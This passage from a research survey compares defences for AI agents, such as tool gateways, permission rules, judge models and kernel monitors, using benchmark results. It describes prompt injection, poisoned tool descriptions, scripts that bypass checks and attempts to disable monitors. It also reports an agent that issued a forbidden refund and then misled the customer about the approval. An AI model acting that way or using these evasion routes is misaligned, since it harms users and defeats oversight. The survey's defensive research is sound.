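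These audits don't measure how often a gap matters in use. One counterexample proves that a route exists, but estimating a rate requires a sample of real work, and Ji and colleagues state that they don't estimate how often ordinary tasks trigger these flaws. Li and colleagues found that a gap doesn't always lead to a failure. With the same model in each harness, the agent contacted the internal machine in five of five runs under Codex CLI, one of five under Gemini CLI and none under Claude Code, although the route was open in all three. In another test, most of the harnesses' tools had no check against overwriting a colleague's simultaneous edit, yet the agent preserved the edit in all 99 valid runs by rereading the file or adding to its end. Such habits make accidents rarer but offer little assurance against an attacker, who can choose the input and try again.

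### Two gateway products

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software, in public preview as of April 2026. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to discover and call tools on separate servers. According to Microsoft, MCP has no built-in check on whether a call may run. The toolkit adds one between the agent and the tool servers. It scans each tool's description for hidden instructions before the model reads it, applies fixed rules to each call, and inspects the reply. In Microsoft's own test, more than one in four attacks succeeded when the only defence was telling the model to follow the rules.

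Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as middleware that runs inside the application, without the isolation an operating system provides. The toolkit checks each call separately, so it can't enforce even a simple rule that depends on an earlier call, such as "no public posts after reading the customer database", though Microsoft plans to add policies on sequences. It also doesn't revoke credentials between tasks, so an agent that received an email token in the morning may still hold it during an unrelated task in the afternoon.

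Google's semantic governance policies put a judge model at the gateway. Pogorelec (2026) reported on the preview on 23 November in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the gateway sits between the agent and both its model and its tools. When the model proposes a tool call, the gateway sends it to the judge with the user's prompt, the chat history, the list of tools and the organisation's plain-English rules. If the call doesn't fit the user's request or breaks a rule, the gateway replaces it with a denial message, so the agent never receives the call.

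In Google's example, as Pogorelec describes it, a finance agent is allowed to send unreleased results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. It also blocks the agent from deleting drafts when the instruction came from hidden text in a document, because the user did not ask for the deletion. Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary from one time to the next. It also advises customers to put facts such as the earnings release date in the agent's instructions, since the judge decides from the conversation and can't look them up.

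The upload command, `python upload.py`, would never reach a gateway in front of the tool servers, but it would reach one placed next to the model to intercept its replies, provided the agent runs behind that gateway. The judge could also read the script in the chat history if the agent had just written it, but would have only the filename if `upload.py` was already in the repository and the agent hadn't opened it.

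Both products fail closed when a check breaks, but not when the check was never connected properly. Microsoft's toolkit denies an action if evaluation fails, but if a developer forgets to load any policies, it allows everything, and its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". In Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the sample set-up blocks calls when the judge doesn't respond. But the gateway uses the judge only for model requests whose URL path matches a list, so requests with other paths get no verdict, and neither do replies that the model streams word by word. Google also has a dry-run mode for testing, which records verdicts but blocks nothing. A team that forgets to switch it off would have a log of denials and no enforcement. An operator can find such gaps by proposing a forbidden action on each route and checking whether it happens.

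### Narrowing the interface

An operator can also reduce the trade-off between seeing an action's purpose and seeing its effects by requiring the agent to state more about each action. Instead of a general shell, the harness offers the agent a tool such as `publish_report(file, destination)` and performs the upload itself. A rule can then check the file and destination against a list. The agent cannot use the tool for anything else, so the remaining risk is bugs in the tool.

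*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) notes that a program can enter an operating system's kernel only through system calls, whose side effects are fully specified. It calls for the platform beneath an agent to intercept and authorise every action in a similar way. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes three narrow interfaces, for the model, tools and storage, as the only ways out of the agent. It also requires, though this is hard to ensure, that the agent have no other access to the model, tools or storage, such as a spare credential, a direct connection to a tool or a file path that avoids the storage interface.

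A restricted shell accepts only commands on a list. This works if the commands are simple, but many of the commands a coding agent needs are not. For example, `make test` runs whatever the project's build file contains, and the agent's job is to edit the project's files. Removing every command that can run code would leave the agent unable to test its own work. Steinder and Franke also argue that permissions can't be listed in advance for an agent that discovers new services as it works.

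Takashita's inventory suggests that it is more practical to leave the agent a general shell but remove its credentials and network access. The agent can then run any code inside the sandbox, but has to use a declared tool to send anything out. `upload.py` would fail to connect, so the agent would have to call `publish_report`. The drawback is that someone has to write a tool for each legitimate kind of outside effect, and developers' scripts can't download packages directly.

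### Whether several filters at one point are depth

Microsoft (2026) says that its toolkit achieves defence in depth through "multiple independent layers that each address different threat categories". This is doubtful in the nuclear safety sense of the term, because if each layer addresses a different threat, there is no second layer to stop a threat when the first fails. Microsoft's page on limitations makes a weaker claim, describing the whole toolkit as one layer among several, with containers and network rules beneath it.

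Zou and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that defence in depth has to span the agent's lifecycle. In their view, most work on agent security builds its depth inside a single layer, for example with several prompt-injection filters in a row. Their design has four layers. The identity layer establishes who is acting and on whose authority. The perception layer labels and filters incoming content. The cognition layer tracks where each item in the agent's memory came from, and the execution layer compares the permissions of a tool call with what the program does on the machine. If a filter misses the planted comment, the execution layer can still block the upload.

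Part of this argument is correct. Filters at one point can check only what passes through it, so even ten filters at a tool gateway can't stop a script that bypasses the gateway. Ray's analysis also implies that filters reading the same information can't together outperform the best single test of that information.

But real filters are usually far from that best test, and a second one may catch what the first misses. Microsoft combines pattern matching with a classifier that looks for dangerous intent "regardless of phrasing", so the classifier may still catch a command that an attacker has rewritten to avoid the patterns. In Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a tutorial built around a mortgage assistant, one gateway checks both whether the agent may use the tool and whether the text contains something it shouldn't. Zou and colleagues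 put four filters in a row inside their perception layer because, they argue, each catches what the one before it missed.

Putting checks in different places does not make them independent. In AgentKernel, the execution layer takes its limits from the identity layer, and content from an agent with a valid identity starts with a higher level of trust. If an attacker redirected such an agent without stealing its identity, its content would still start with that higher trust at the next agent's perception layer. A failure in one layer might therefore spread to another. Zou and colleagues assert that this does not happen, but an argument from the design can't establish that.

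The IAEA's test of whether one cause can defeat two levels is more useful than counting filters or places. Two judge models in the harness may both approve `upload.py` because they read the same misleading comment in it. That comment has no effect on an address list at the network boundary, which fails for a different reason, such as the attacker being able to receive files through a permitted site.

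## Experiments with checks on the tool call

Researchers measure how often a check stops harmful actions by giving an agent many tasks, attacking it during some of them and counting the outcomes. Much of this work places the check at the tool call, using permission rules, records of where each value came from, or judge models.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of these studies use a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 tasks for a user and 27 goals for an attacker. At the bank, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The attacker can't talk to the agent, so the benchmark plants the attacker's instruction in data that the agent has to read for the task. Pairing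 each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. (Later versions seem to have more: *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a figure of over 900, so percentages from different papers may not cover the same cases.)

After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the scorer because an injection that fools the agent might fool the scorer too. The code produces two main scores:

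- Attack success is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- Tasks completed is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes, with or without an attack under way.

The two scores are informative only together, because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and an agent too weak to follow the attacker's instructions also looks secure. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding an injection detector lowered that success rate to 8%.

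The attack success rate also differs from a check's miss rate because its denominator includes every case, even those in which the model ignored the injection and the check had nothing to stop.

### Permission rules on tools and arguments

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a check that compares each tool call with a list of rules. A rule names a tool and can restrict its arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages to only one recipient. The check blocks any call that matches no rule and tells the agent why, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

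Few users would write such a list for every task, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. An injection could also manipulate this model, so Progent uses a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, to check whether each proposed change would allow any call that the current list does not. Changes that would allow new calls need approval, and the rest take effect immediately.

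In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" asks. The agent's list of permissions starts with one entry, which allows it to search for that email.

| What the agent reads | Proposed change to the rules | Solver's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
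| The user's Slack name is `alice` | Allow Slack messages to `alice` only | Narrowing, takes effect |
| A recent email contains an injection: forward the inbox to an outside address | Allow sending email | Expansion, needs approval |

If the approver refuses the last change, the check blocks the forwarding even when the injection has fooled both the agent and the model that drafts the rules.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent remained about as useful. On Agent Security Bench, another set of attacks on agents, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. The AgentDojo figures suggest that Progent failed to stop roughly one in 40 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, though this estimate is imprecise because an agent may act differently after a refusal. About 6% of the proposed rule changes needed approval.

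The solver's verdicts are exact, but they don't separate good requests from bad ones. Alice's to-do list and the injection both arrived by email and both called for more permissions. Refusing every expansion would block the user's task along with the attack, while accepting every expansion would let the attack through whenever the drafting model had been fooled. The approver must therefore still judge each expansion, though this happens much less often than if a person had to approve every call. The final rules also allow any text in a message to `alice`, so an injection that falsified the summary would pass. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent doesn't address attacks on the agent's text output and that its guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete.

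The first list of rules is also a weak point, because the solver controls only later additions. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, attacked Progent and four other defences through the tool descriptions, which a model reads before it makes any call. They poisoned about 40% of the tools and added text designed to mislead the model that drafts Progent's rules. Attack success stayed relatively high under all five defences.

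Rules can also be general patterns that apply to every task. *AEGIS*, by Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), searches the arguments of each call for 22 patterns, such as signs of a database attack or the path of a password file. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set. It also blocked six of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%, and all six were database queries that contained an "or" condition. The perfect score on attacks is less informative than the false-positive rate, because Yuan and colleagues drew the attacks from documented techniques of the kinds that the patterns describe. They acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants.

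### Tracking where each value came from

A permission rule can check that an email goes to an approved address, but often nobody can list the good addresses in advance. An alternative is to check where the address came from, and let the agent use one that the user typed but not one from a stranger's web page.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds the agent around this idea. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps, which an ordinary interpreter runs. When a step requires reading untrusted text, for instance to find a meeting time in an email, a second model with no tools extracts the value. An injection can make that model return a false time but can't add a step to the program. The interpreter records the source of each value, and before a tool call it checks whether values from those sources may go into the call's arguments. *Causality Laundering*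 (Chinaei, 2026) describes CaMeL as changing how the agent is built instead of guarding an existing one.

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL resists attacks on AgentDojo substantially better than three simpler defences: removing tools that the task doesn't need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after each tool result. The drop in completed tasks is comparatively small. But like Dongol's proofs, the design needs a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. This makes it awkward to use for the request to follow Alice's to-do list, where the steps are in the email, and for most coding work.

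Chinaei's own design, the Agentic Reference Monitor, sits between the agent and its tool servers without changing the agent. The monitor keeps a graph of tool calls and the data they returned, and assigns each item one of five trust levels. A call gets the lowest trust level of anything that contributed to it. Suppose a contact lookup returns a name from the company's records and an email address that an outsider supplied. The monitor can give the name a higher trust level than the address, and it then blocks an email to that address.

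This is one of four layers, and any layer can veto a call:

1. Fixed limits refuse very long arguments, protected file paths, text that looks like a credential, more than 100 calls to one tool, and tools whose definition has changed since their first use.
2. The trust graph refuses calls that depend on untrusted data.
3. Rules derived from each tool's definition restrict likely hiding places for stolen data, such as optional comment fields.
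4. The operator's own rules set permitted tools and budgets.

Chinaei tested the monitor on three hand-made attacks. One used a formatting tool to disguise the origin of text from a malicious email, and another used the contact record. The third exploited the information that a refusal can reveal, for example that a protected file exists. The monitor stopped all three, while a version whose second layer only checked that a value had appeared somewhere in the session stopped none.

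This comparison shows what the graph adds, but Chinaei designed each attack so that the graph would make the difference. The other three layers were the same in both versions and allowed the final call of every attack. So although each of the monitor's four layers can veto a call, only the graph protected against these attacks.

The test also gives no false-positive rate, which is likely to be high because the rule that stops a disguised malicious email would also stop a legitimate summary of the user's inbox. Both depend on text that outsiders wrote. Chinaei notes that real work may need a trusted step that checks a value and raises its trust level, but leaves the design of that step open. The monitor also assumes that the earlier data used in each argument has already been identified. CaMeL's interpreter can track this data because it runs the program, but in an ordinary agent a language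 model writes the arguments, and it is hard to tell which of the text it read influenced them.

### Judge models

A judge model, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, works without a list of permissions or a record of sources. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a judge model on AgentDojo.

Shi, Wang and colleagues, who poisoned the tool descriptions, built a defence in which a model checks each call before it runs. The model judges whether the call is a plausible next step, given the user's request and the calls already approved, and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier tool results. A call must pass both checks. If it fails either, the defence moves the tool to a separate list. It then prompts the agent for its next step twice, each time showing it only the descriptions on one list, so that a poisoned description on one list can't influence the use of tools on the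 other.

To see what the judge does by itself, they ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, first with the whole defence and then with the judge alone:

| | Whole defence | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 72.2% | 55.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 58.8% | 26.8% |

The judge alone was just as secure, but with it the agent finished fewer than half as many tasks under attack. A refusal didn't remove the poisoned description that had misled the agent, so the agent could go on making bad proposals. The harness's response to a refusal can evidently matter as much to the user as the verdict.

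The same researchers tried to defeat their defence with attacks written for it. Adding claims that the malicious step was legitimate had no effect, as expected, since neither check reads the tool descriptions that contained those claims. Automated methods that repeatedly rewrite an attack did slightly better, and the best raised attack success from zero to 2.1%. These tests provide little evidence about ordinary prompt injection, which arrives in tool results. The second check does read tool results, so an attacker could use them to address the judge directly.

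### Rules and a judge on the same tasks

Comparing figures across these studies is risky because the attacks, models and tasks differ. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested rules and a judge on the same tasks. Its agent is a shop's customer-service assistant with 33 tools. A language model plays the attacker, a customer who wants something the shop's policy forbids, hasn't seen that policy, and changes tactics after each refusal. Other episodes contain only honest requests.

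In one episode with no check on the tool call, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 issued a refund that a check would need to stop. The customer wanted the refund as store credit, which requires an approval on the account, and there wasn't one. The agent refused twice. When the customer suggested that the agent's records might be out of date, the agent issued the credit to see whether the system would reject it. The system accepted it because the shop's software relies on the agent to check for an approval. The agent then told the customer that an approval must have existed after all.

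For the rule check, Hashemi Rad and colleagues translated the policy by hand into code that compares each proposed change with the account records. It never sees the conversation. The judge, a model from the same family as the agent, reads the conversation, the policy, the records and a checklist of requirements for each tool. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent:

| | No check | Compiled rules | Checklist judge |
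|---|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | none | 232 | 264 |
| Calls blocked | none | 3 | 51 |
| Honest episodes with any block | none | 0% | 15.5% |
| Honest episodes in which an authorised call never got through | none | 0% | 8.2% |
| Honest requests completed | 94.5% | 93.8% | 85.0% |
| Attack episodes that ended in failure | 42 of 149 (28.2%) | 39 of 146 (26.7%) | 37 of 146 (25.3%) |

The judge blocked 17 times as many calls as the rules, yet only two fewer attack episodes ended in failure, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of the reason is that the benchmark also fails an episode if the agent resists the attack but doesn't then complete the legitimate request that the customer falls back on. Without a check, Opus made a forbidden call in only nine of the 149 episodes. The other 33 failures were due to unfinished legitimate work, which blocking calls can't fix.

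The results for all six models tested give the checks more to do. On average, the agent took a forbidden or unauthorised action in 17.3% of attack episodes without a check, 8.4% with the rules and 6.6% with the judge. It completed 92.7% of honest requests without a check, 95.6% with the rules and 85.9% with the judge. The judge may therefore be slightly better at stopping violations, but it is much worse for honest customers. If one conversation in 100 were an attack, these averages would mean that choosing the judge over the rules costs about 500 honest requests for each extra violation it prevents. (The benchmark counts a transfer to a human as a failure, so some of those customers would only have had to wait.)

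The rules did better overall for this shop. Conditions favoured them, since the shop had a written policy, a fixed set of tools, and records of who had approved what. Even so, the rules had two known gaps. One was a password reset sent to an address on file. Every argument in the call was correct, but the customer had said in the conversation that she no longer had access to that mailbox, so only a check that reads the conversation could catch the problem.

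The judge's errors are harder to list in advance. In one honest episode, the back office had already approved a refund, and the account held the entry that the shop's policy uses to record a completed review. The judge found the entry but still blocked the refund three times, on the grounds that nobody had established that the review was complete. Removing the judge's checklist reduced the share of honest episodes with a wrongful block from 8.2% to 4.3%, but 39 of 147 attack episodes then ended in failure, about the same rate as with the rules.

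The other experiments fit the same pattern. Rules are predictable. The pattern matcher's six false positives, for example, had a single cause, which an operator can find and correct. But somebody has to write the rules, and they cover only the cases they specify. A judge can assess requests that nobody foresaw, but it can also make unexpected errors. Progent combines the two by having a model draft the rules and a solver control their expansion, which moves the unpredictability to the drafting and the approvals.

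### What these experiments assume

In all of these tests, every action that matters passes through the check. AgentDojo has 74 tools, each a short function with declared arguments, and the agent can affect the simulated world only by calling one. Progent also assumes that every external effect goes through a tool call. These studies set coverage to 100% in the formula for the share of harmful actions that take effect, and measure what remains. Chinaei states that complete mediation depends on the deployer routing every call through the monitor, and Yuan and colleagues exclude calls made outside the software they instrument.

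This premise doesn't hold for a coding agent with a shell, as `python upload.py` showed. Progent's 1.0% therefore can't be applied to such an agent, even if the rules were equally good.

The attacks are also weaker than a determined person's would be. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against the next, and they intended AgentDojo to be extended as attackers adapted. TACT-Bench gives some idea of how much the attacker's effort matters. A simulated customer with the attacker's goals but no prepared tactics caused failure in 20.5% of episodes, averaged over the six models with no check in place. Prepared tactics that adapted to the agent's replies raised this to 39.3%. The rate was 56.3% when the customer made an unrelated honest request before attacking in the same conversation.

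The checks helped little when the customer in this last attack was also more commanding. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 51.3% of episodes without a check, 47.2% with the rules and 46.1% with the judge. Part of the judge's small advantage came from episodes in which the agent handed the customer to a human before the attack began, which the benchmark excludes.

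## Experiments with checks at the operating-system boundary

The premise of those experiments fails when a coding agent has a shell, because a tool call can name a script without showing the harmful action inside it. But a script can do very little without the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or contact a server, it has to make a system call, which is a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. This holds for every program on the machine, whatever language it is written in.

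Here, much simplified, are the system calls behind the harmful version of `python upload.py`:

```
execve   python upload.py     start Python on the script
open     upload.py            read the script
open     .env                 read the password file
connect  203.0.113.9          contact the outside address
send     (encrypted data)     send the contents
```

A check on system calls can use all five lines, whereas a check on the command line can use only the first. If the system-call check runs before the kernel executes each call, it can stop the script at the third or fourth line.

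Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, hid 85 attacks in a tool's code, 85 in a script already on the machine and 85 in a project's own tests. Drift, a defence in which a model compares each tool call with a plan, stopped none of the 255. When the harmful command appeared openly in the agent's instructions, 34% of attacks succeeded against Drift.

### Running the command first and deciding afterwards

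The surest way to learn what a command does is to run it, but by then the damage may be done. *Tether*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, avoids this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system:

1. Tether puts a temporary layer over the real files. The command can read the real files, but everything it writes goes into the layer.
2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, and a proxy on the same machine holds each outgoing network request.
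3. Tether translates the record into a short list of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
4. A monitor compares each abstract action with the policy and updates the sensitivity labels on the files involved.
5. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards the layer and drops the request it was holding.

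The translation in step 3 can only be approximate, because system calls don't show what a program does with data in its own memory. Tether keeps a list of the files each process has read. When the process writes to a file, Tether treats everything on the list as possibly copied into it, so a script that reads `a.txt` and then writes an unrelated word to `b.txt` counts as copying `a.txt` to `b.txt`. When a process prints to the screen, Tether treats every file on its list as read by the agent, because the agent receives the output.

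In the paper's example, an agent may read a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, but must not send it to an outside site. It may send that site a status report, `report.txt`. The inventory is initially labelled Sensitive, and everything else is labelled Public. One rule allows only Public files to be uploaded.

| Step | What the command does | Label of the report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | allow |
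| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | changes from Public to Sensitive | allow |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | refuse |

Steps 1 and 3 are identical commands. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, each copy keeps the label and the same rule still blocks the upload.

Schneider's two-state monitor would also stop step 3, but it would refuse every later upload as well. Because Tether labels individual files, the agent can still copy a public template to a new file and upload that. The agent's own context, the text it has in front of it, also has a label. The rules for updating labels are simple if "max" means the more restrictive of two labels:

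- Reading file *f* into the context sets the context's label to max(context, *f*).
- Writing to *f* from the context sets *f*'s label to max(*f*, context).
- Copying *f* to *g* sets *g*'s label to that of *f*, or of *g*'s folder if that is more restrictive, and leaves the context alone.

Once the agent has printed the inventory on its screen, the full policy used in the tests blocks all uploads to outside sites, because the agent could have typed the contents into anything. Tether then behaves like the two-state monitor.

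Labels require fewer rules than a log of past events. Dogwood, a policy engine from Amazon, keeps such a log, and a Dogwood rule can block the upload of a file that an earlier command copied from the inventory. But *Tether* points out that copying the file through one temporary file needs a second rule, and copying it through two needs a third. If there are *m* ways to copy a file, the rules must cover *m*^*j* patterns for a chain of *j* copies, and a longer chain matches none of them.

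Like Ligatti and colleagues' edit automaton, Tether holds file changes back until they are known to obey the rule, committing the layer if they do and discarding it if they don't. Network requests are harder to hold back because a command often waits for a reply before it continues, so Tether has to allow or block each request based on the system calls so far. If the command later breaks a rule, Tether can discard its file changes but can't recall a request it has already forwarded.

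### What the proofs cover

The policy in the tests has 24 rules, enough that a mistake could go unnoticed. *Tether* therefore states seven properties that the policy should have and proves them in Lean for runs of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context. Another is that Sensitive data can travel only to the local machine and the application's own services. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step.

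The proofs cover abstract actions, however, so they can't reveal a copy that the translation misses. Linux offers many ways to copy a file, so the researchers generated random chains of copies whose correct verdict they knew, carried out each copy by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's verdicts with the correct ones. They also had a model try to defeat Tether on ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task. At first 40% of the attacks succeeded, partly because the tracer missed hard links, which are second names for the same file. By the third version, none succeeded, although this test discarded any command that Tether can't model.

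### Results, and the runs left out

The main test replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering on simulated production systems). In the harmful runs, the agent pursued a harmful side goal alongside its task. *Tether* compares its results with those of a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, running in an open-source reimplementation of Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers ran this judge with its default rules and again with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

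| | Tether | Judge, default rules | Judge, given the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs blocked, both benchmarks | 344 of 344 (100%) | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 307 of 344 (89.2%) |
| Honest runs blocked, both benchmarks | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |
| Honest runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | 2.3% | 35.3% | 14.7% |
| Honest runs blocked, LinuxArena | 5.0% | 5.7% | 1.7% |

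These figures count whole runs, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's own figures for its judge, which count single actions.

The policy made the judge less intrusive but no safer, since the judge sometimes allowed requests to addresses that the policy didn't list. With either set of instructions, the judge missed attacks inside scripts, and its verdict on the same run could change from one attempt to the next. The judge and Tether were closer on LinuxArena than the totals suggest. The judge with the policy missed two of 145 harmful runs and blocked 23 honest ones, while Tether missed no harmful runs and blocked 69 honest ones. Some operators would accept the two misses to have fewer honest runs blocked.

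Most of Tether's 74 false positives are debatable, because a cautious operator might want to know about them. In 50, the agent changed a protected system file that the task hadn't mentioned, for example while installing a package, and in seven it contacted a host that the task hadn't declared. In the other 17, a command such as a search through every file happened to open a secret one. Even so, at a false-positive rate of 4.7%, if one run in 1,000 were harmful, Tether would stop that run and about 47 harmless ones.

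The perfect score applies only to runs that the researchers classed as in scope. To be in scope, a run had to consist entirely of actions that ran in the foreground, that the tracer could record and that Tether could translate. This left out three groups:

- runs that the researchers could not replay to the end, or that needed outside services they could not imitate
- runs in which the agent started background processes or used a database
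- runs in which the harm lay in the meaning of what the agent wrote, such as a malicious change to code that it was allowed to edit

*Tether* reports that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs need a check that reads content, which no monitor of this type can do. A stricter policy that forbids background processes and databases would intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% of runs, respectively. The paper gives no false-positive rate for that policy, and the rate could be high because honest work on a server often needs a database.

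The 344 harmful runs are therefore only those that Tether was built to follow. In the formula for the share of harmful actions that take effect, the test found a miss rate *m* of zero but did not measure the coverage *c*. A fair test of coverage would start from all harmful runs and count those outside Tether's scope as missed, unless the stricter policy stopped them. An attacker who knows the scope also has a strong reason to work outside it.

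The figures may also overstate Tether's performance. The researchers had a language model draft the policy, ran it on traces from the same benchmarks, and revised it until it stopped blocking too much legitimate work. They also set each task's permitted files and hosts from its description, though without looking at the harmful side goals. The default judge needed none of this preparation. On unfamiliar tasks, Tether's false-positive rate would probably be higher until someone repeated this preparation.

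### A model that rules on single system calls

AgentBouncer, the system that Joos and Pradel built, does without a list of permitted files for each task. A feature of the Linux kernel passes each system call that touches a file, a process or the network to AgentBouncer before the kernel carries it out. A proxy decrypts web requests, so that AgentBouncer has the full address and contents and not just a number on port 443. Three components then share the decisions:

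- A preset profile of 60 permissions allows what nearly every program needs, such as running the system's own commands and reading shared code libraries.
- A model decides on requests that the profile doesn't cover. It gets the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call, and the request itself. It refuses anything unsafe. For the rest, the less clearly the task needs the access, the surer the model must be that it is harmless.
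- A cache stores the model's decisions until the run ends. The model can also extend a permission to a whole folder, for example one where the tests write temporary files.

Tasks without an attack required an average of 28,167 decisions each. The profile made 96.7% of these and the cache 3.3%, which left an average of 7.8 decisions per task for the model. Joos and Pradel calculate that the decisions would have taken more than 25 hours per task if the model had made them all.

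The security test paired 85 harmful goals with real bug-fixing tasks and delivered each goal in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks. One of the four ways was to add an instruction to the task description. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both the agent and the judge of system calls.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved, no attack | Added run time, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 99.4% | 71.5% | none |
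| Preset profile alone | 0% | 8.2% | not given |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% | 356% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 79% |

The profile alone stopped every attack, but it also blocked the agent from editing the project. With 85 tasks, the differences between 71.5%, 72.9% and 76.5% could easily be due to chance.

AgentSentinel, an earlier system, watches events on the machine, checks them with a model after they have happened, and kills the process if the model flags them. In Joos and Pradel's test, it killed the process too late to prevent any of the harm in 24 attacks, and after part of the harm was done in 37 more. Deleting a file takes a single system call, so there may be no later call at which to intervene. AgentSentinel also queried its model 63.7 times per task, which accounts for most of the time it added.

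AgentBouncer raised the average run time from 60 to 108 seconds. Its model takes about 3.3 seconds per decision, so the average of 7.8 decisions per run accounts for roughly half of the increase. Intercepting all the other calls probably accounts for some of the rest.

Refusing one system call does less damage than refusing a whole command. AgentBouncer wrongly refused a system call in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result. The program gets an ordinary "permission denied" error, which many programs can handle. For instance, a command that lists files looks up the owners' names in a system file, and prints their numeric IDs if it can't read that file.

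Most of the 36 successful attacks involved an action that isn't clearly harmful in isolation, such as reading a configuration file that might be sensitive. The model is also told which file a program is trying to write to, but not what the program would write. Appending a line to the shell's start-up file can be a normal part of installing software or a way to plant malicious code, and five of the 20 attacks of this kind succeeded. Two attacks succeeded because of the cache. In one, the model had allowed a harmless search to read a file under `/sys`, where Linux exposes hardware settings, and had extended the permission to everything under `/sys`. A malicious tool later read another setting there without any check.

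### Holding operations inside the kernel

Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) describe their system, Argus, in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. Argus makes part of the decision in the kernel, where its checks run as eBPF programs, and needs no change to the agent.

Argus first has a model list the files and hosts named in the user's request and what the user wants done with each. It then discards every entry that it can't match to the user's exact words. Argus accepts text as the user's only if the kernel detected it arriving through a trusted channel, such as the keyboard or the command line, so an instruction in a web page can't grant permissions. If the user asks for a summary of `report.txt`, the agent may read the file but not delete it.

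The kernel programs divide operations into two groups. They hold the first group, which could affect things outside the agent's own work: sending data, changing files outside the project, deleting files that existed before the session, and sending signals to unrelated processes. If the request or the operator's settings permit the operation, it goes ahead at once. If not, a separate program examines it further and may ask a model. If no approval arrives, Argus kills the process concerned, and the agent sees that its command has failed and can try something else. Argus only observes the second group, which includes reading files, starting programs and writing inside the project, and these operations go ahead immediately.

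The test used 126 attack scenarios, most of them prompt injections, and 43 harmless tasks. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of five attempts, which is a stricter test of the defence than a single attempt.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no check | Attacks that succeeded, with Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
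| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

(The per-suite results imply that the figure for GPT-5.1 with Argus includes 15 attempts to kill the monitor, all of which failed, while the other figures leave that group out. On the same basis as the rest it would be about 44%.)

With Argus running, an average of 74.1% of attacks failed, including those that the agent itself declined to carry out. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 91.9% on its own. Argus did best against attacks that ran unusual commands or tried to access credentials, and worst against those whose harmful operations resembled normal work, such as reading files, searching and fetching web pages. In those three groups, between 53% and 80% of attacks succeeded against the three models other than Claude Opus 4.7. With GLM-5.2, Argus also raised a false alarm on all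 five harmless web tasks.

Six scenarios tested Argus's rules for authorising connections. For both GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, half of these attacks succeeded with or without Argus. However, every attempt to switch the monitor off failed. It runs under a different user account, outside the agent's processes, so it is better protected from tampering than a check whose settings file the agent can edit.

Moving a check into the kernel evidently doesn't determine how good its decisions are. Kashyap and colleagues call this boundary action-complete because no rewording of an injected instruction can avoid it. That is right about observing actions, but the system still has to interpret each action it observes, and Argus leaves the hard cases to a small language model.

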